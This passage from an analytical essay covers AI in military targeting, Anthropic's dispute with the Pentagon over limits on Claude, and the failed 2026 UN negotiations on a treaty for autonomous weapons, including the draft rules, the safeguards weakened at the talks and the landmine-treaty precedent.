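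CNN based the story on four unnamed sources and couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is plausible but speculative, since China might only have protested a mistaken boarding.

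The second use of AI may have been more dangerous. People would have questioned a rough note from a chatbot, but a report in the usual format looked like the work of an analyst who had checked the facts. People caught the mistake by going back to the evidence instead of rereading the report. Schuler adds that the American military has no single standard for verifying AI-produced information, so the next report may not get the same scrutiny.

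Investigators of the strike on the Iranian school found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A language model that searched every relevant note before the strike could have found the warning. Such a tool can save lives if officers use it to look for reasons not to attack, but it can endanger them if officers accept its reasons to attack.

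Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over who sets the limits on such uses. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military work, including intelligence analysis and planning, but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its role in military contracts. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split.

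The department had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. It would be strange if a rifle maker could veto particular battles. But a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a job the product can't do safely, and Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail. "Any lawful purpose" permits a lot, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The phrase also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the developer, the contractor that builds the model into a military system, the operator and the commander, a question raised in a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

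The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Claude was still part of Maven. The two sides had disagreed about weapons that act without a person, but not about using a chatbot to help people choose targets. Anthropic's limit would not have prevented a case like the Chinese ship, in which a person made every decision after reading a false report.

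## Law and the treaty negotiations

A good deal of general law already applies to autonomous weapons, although the fourth step of the argument for nearer danger is that little law restrains them. No treaty deals with them specifically, and in November 2026 governments again failed to start negotiating one. Their disagreement is mostly about whether the general law is enough.

### What already binds armies

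The law of war covers every weapon, including those that didn't exist when governments agreed the rules. An army that lets a drone pick its own target still has to respect distinction, proportionality and precaution, and those rules already prohibit the clearest abuses. For example, unless the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was serving a military purpose, Russia had no right to attack it, whether a pilot or software chose the propane tank as the target.

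The rules give less guidance in closer cases. If a commander releases a drone to hunt for army trucks along 10 km of road, the law requires every feasible precaution. But it doesn't specify how long the drone may search, how wide an area it may cover, or how high the software's confidence must be that a truck is military. Conscientious lawyers could disagree on the answers. Supporters of a treaty want it to settle questions like these.

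Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires governments to review each new weapon they develop or buy and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Governments don't have to publish their reviews, and a software update that takes minutes to install can make a finished review out of date.

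Some national rules go further. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, and Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets. But a government can waive or rewrite its own rules. The European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest general laws on AI, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that buys software for recognising people may therefore have to meet strict European standards that don't apply to an army putting the same software in a drone.

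The fourth step is therefore only partly right. Plenty of law applies to autonomous weapons, but armies largely police their own compliance, and none of the international rules was written with these weapons in mind.

### What the UN draft would prohibit

Most governments that want new law favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The draft that the GGE on LAWS had reached by December 2025 follows this structure. Its first tier contains four prohibitions:

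1. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or can't comply with the law of war for some other reason.
2. Nobody may use one if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.
3. Nobody may use one to attack civilians or civilian objects.
4. Governments must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply, except for a few to use in training and in developing countermeasures.

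The first three restate existing law, so they would ban little or nothing that armies may lawfully use today. A Harpy would comply with all three if its crew chose the area carefully. The fourth would have made more difference, because it applied to factories and exporters before anyone fired a weapon.

The ICRC has proposed a ban on targeting people and a limit to objects that are military by nature. These two additions would make a treaty go beyond existing rules. Together they would rule out both the reported test near Bakhmut and the attack in Zaporizhzhia, since a propane tank is not military by nature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

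### What "control" would require

The second tier regulates every other autonomous weapon. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures governments should take to ensure it. The table applies the main measures to the drone hunting for army trucks.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it could mean for this drone |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | An officer decides before launch that it is lawful to attack army trucks on this road |
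| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | It may attack one truck, within 20 minutes, along 10 km of road |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | It can't start attacking buses because it has found no trucks |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | A radio command stops it, or a timer does |
| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | It can't follow a truck into the next village |

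None of these measures requires a person to approve the particular truck. The draft would therefore let machines select targets, with supervision (step 3 on the working scale) or without it (step 4). A drone with no antenna could comply if it disabled itself after a set time.

Critics can fairly object that "context-appropriate" lets each government judge its own behaviour, but a single fixed standard would be hard to write. If a person had to approve every target, a ship's anti-missile gun would be useless. A rule loose enough to allow the gun would be far too loose for a drone over a town.

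The draft also calls for realistic testing, operator training, steps to counter automation bias, and incident investigations. These measures could prevent many mistakes, and they would burden an army much less than giving up the weapons would.

### Twelve years of talks

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up the expert group, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

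The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, moved faster, though its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. A third passed in committee in November 2025 by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The third resolution urged the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States voted for the first resolution but against the third.

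In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a binding treaty. By March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, was saying governments would realistically miss it, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

### The weakened expert report

The expert group held the last session of its 2024–2026 mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and its draft lost several safeguards in the final two days. On 3 September In den Bosch removed the clause on making and transferring weapons. He explained that some governments rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken duties they already had (UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

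The next day, American and Russian opposition put the whole report in doubt, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Each delegation had about 10 legal experts. Smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes, Tan (2026) adds in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety provisions in UN talks on AI weapons").

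| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only against objects that are military by nature | Gone by the July 2026 draft |
| No making or transferring of weapons that can't comply with the law | Gone on 3 September |
| Weapons must work predictably and reliably | Gone on 4 September |
| Ethical considerations in using the weapons | Gone on 4 September |
| A person reviews targets that AI has identified | Gone on 4 September |
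| Legal review of weapons after modification | Left for later talks |

The language on predictability had already disappeared once. Participants complained in January that it was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. It was back by July, and in August the ICRC called it essential.

The *Post* relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public statement a week later supports the *Post*'s account. At a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States told the same meeting that the group had simply run out of time on some topics. Both could be true, because 15 hours of changes to the text on the last day would leave little time to agree on anything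 else.

Tan reports that several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The United States is therefore unlikely to have thought them unworkable. It may have objected to making them international commitments, or wanted to keep its options open while it revised the directive.

The group nevertheless adopted a report by consensus, with an agreed description of the weapons, some prohibitions and a requirement for human control. Human Rights Watch regretted the losses in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but judged the text sufficient to start negotiations.

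### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 was to decide what came next. There were two plans for a treaty. An Irish-led group wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. A slower plan with wider support would have set a 2028 deadline. A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the main convention, and the CCW already has five.

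Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, objecting to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Diplomats had predicted this in Løvold (2026), *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported the dispute.

The most detailed account of the remaining days is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold supports a treaty, but news reports match his account of the outcome. Diplomats put square brackets around words that some governments don't accept, and by Thursday evening every operative part of the 2028 proposal was in brackets.

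| When | Wording under discussion | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" | Agreement on either word |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules as the main aim |
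| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The commitment to a protocol |
| About 2 am on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding rules |
| By 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text during the week, but in his account only Russia was still refusing in the last hours. The conference ended just before 5 am, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

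Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement".

A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that treaty five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, while the new mandate specifies only an instrument. The new mandate is still a small advance on the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument. It also gives Russia and the United States two more chances to use a veto, first over the text and then over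 its legal status.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), a commentary written before the conference, argues that a "ban or bust" view of the talks can hide points on which governments agree. That is a fair warning against calling the whole process worthless. But the conference showed that an agreement on substance is worth little if one government can refuse to write it down as law.

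### How many governments want a treaty?

Reports of the conference give different numbers of supporters because they count different things.

| Number of countries | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 50 | A call on 22 October 2026 for a strict negotiating mandate |
| Over 70, including 66 CCW members | Negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text, by August 2026 |
| 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it, halfway through the conference |
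| Over 100 | A new law on autonomous weapons, according to the *Guardian* |
| Over 120 | A binding treaty in principle, in campaigners' running tally of countries inside and outside the CCW |
| 156 | The General Assembly's committee resolution in 2025 |

The figure of over 70 comes from Stop Killer Robots (2026), and the same campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count of 98. The smaller numbers measure firmer commitments. A government can support a treaty in principle for years without acting on it, whereas the 50 asked for a specific mandate. The 98 include some that were only open to the idea. If all 98 are CCW members, they make up about three quarters of the membership, but under the CCW's rules even 127 of the 128 members would not be enough.

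### Why governments disagree

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said human control was important, but each government should decide how to exercise it. It also argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful, as Arkin hopes robots that obey the law will. Russia's argument is hard to take at face value because its pilots have hunted civilians around Kherson.

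The United States also thinks existing law is enough and prefers voluntary norms. In September it asked for more meetings, smaller groups of legal and technical experts, and exchanges between governments about how they apply the law. Its best argument is that governments should understand the technology before they write binding rules, and that the countries that build the weapons need to take part in such work.

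But voluntary pledges have a poor record. More than 60 countries endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the two countries opposed two nonbinding General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2025.

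India wants more time for talks, and fears that rules could stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. It also noted that countries face different threats, a reasonable point from a country with two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders. Israel opposed a timetable for a treaty and has long argued that more precise weapons can spare civilians. According to the UN transcript for 4 September, Turkey said that the talks should not lead to a binding treaty and that control need not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

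China's position is harder to classify. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everyone could accept. China risks little by saying this as long as other states are sure to object, and rules based on its own narrow definition would not restrict its weapons.

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) suspects that military advantage and great-power status matter most to the governments that resist a treaty. This is probably right, but it doesn't refute those governments' arguments. Smaller countries have interests too, since those that were never going to build the weapons would give up the least under a treaty.

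The majority mainly argues that governments wrote the law of war for people who decide on particular attacks, not for software that makes those decisions later. In den Bosch told Reuters that some governments think new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability (ThePrint carried the report). Austria added that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The September events support Austria's view, because the two strongest military powers at the talks would not agree in writing that a weapon should be predictable.

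Ukraine has more at stake than most other states in the majority, because it is fighting one of the countries that blocked the talks. A total ban would hurt Ukraine if Russia stayed outside it, but a two-tier treaty would hurt it much less. Ukraine could keep terminal guidance, which falls outside the definition. Even under the ICRC's stricter version, it could still send autonomous drones to find bombers at an airbase in Crimea, because bombers are military by nature. It could not use drones that hunt soldiers by themselves, which is the use it has the weakest case for.

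### Could anyone check the software?

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one that a pilot flies. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the software, and even a thorough inspection would be out of date after the next update. Turkey has also insisted that nothing in the expert report should require governments to share source code or training data.

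Supporters of a treaty can reply that most of the law of war has no inspectors either. Investigators usually prove violations afterwards, from witnesses, wreckage and records. A treaty could help them by requiring each weapon to log how it selected its target. A ban on targeting people would also be easier to check than a general duty of control, because investigators who recover a weapon's computer could check whether its software lists "person" as a target.

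This reply is more convincing about the use of weapons than about their development. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. A government that expects its rivals to cheat will want its own autonomous weapons in reserve. A treaty without inspections could still make armies more reluctant to use the weapons, but it probably wouldn't stop an arms race.

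### Will the definition age?

The expert group defined the weapons by what they can do. A definition based on today's technology could soon be useless, because engineers could get around a mention of cameras or neural networks, for instance, by using something else. On 4 September In den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that the group had rejected versions based on a system's purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rules by marketing an autonomous drone as a piloted one.

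He also confirmed that, as under the Pentagon's directive, people can choose a particular formation as a target, but a weapon that chooses from a class of targets is autonomous.

A definition based on capability will last longer, but it also covers a drone that could choose its own target even if its pilot never uses that function. An army might therefore have to apply the rules to many drones that people fly by hand. An update can also give an ordinary drone this capability, so governments would need to review weapons again after each important change, which is one of the points the September report left unresolved.

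### The landmine treaty

The most common objection to a treaty is that the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons won't sign it. Campaigners usually answer with the example of anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW, which decides by consensus, could agree on only modest limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a total ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined.

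The ban on anti-personnel mines still changed how armies behaved. Countries that joined it destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade almost disappeared, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States refused to sign but hardly used the mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. A treaty can therefore influence countries outside it, partly by making a weapon disreputable and harder to buy.

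The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has fared worse recently. Mine casualties have risen again, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. The United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, even though Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine has declared that it is suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for. About 160 countries remain in the treaty, but most of them face no threat comparable to Russia.

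Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines were. By the 1990s many generals thought mines had limited military value, and photographs of injured children made the harm easy to understand. Armies expect autonomous weapons to become more useful, and few people can name a victim of one.

Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one outside the CCW, either among themselves, as Canada's group did, or through the General Assembly, which adopted a treaty on the arms trade by majority vote in 2013. Løvold thinks they now have no other choice. Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol, but that conference would probably still need consensus to adopt one.

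South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks, and Russia and India also want to keep them in the CCW. South Africa is sincere in its warning because it wants a negotiating mandate, but the warning also suits governments that can use the CCW's consensus rule to block such a mandate. A treaty without the great powers would bind few of the armies now testing these weapons. It could still restrict exports, set a standard for judging attacks, and give engineers and companies a reason to refuse certain work.

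The withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that governments should also be careful about how much they prohibit. A country that feels threatened is likely to abandon a total ban when the ban matters most. A two-tier treaty would let it keep radar hunters, anti-missile guns and drones that search for tanks, so it would have less reason to leave.
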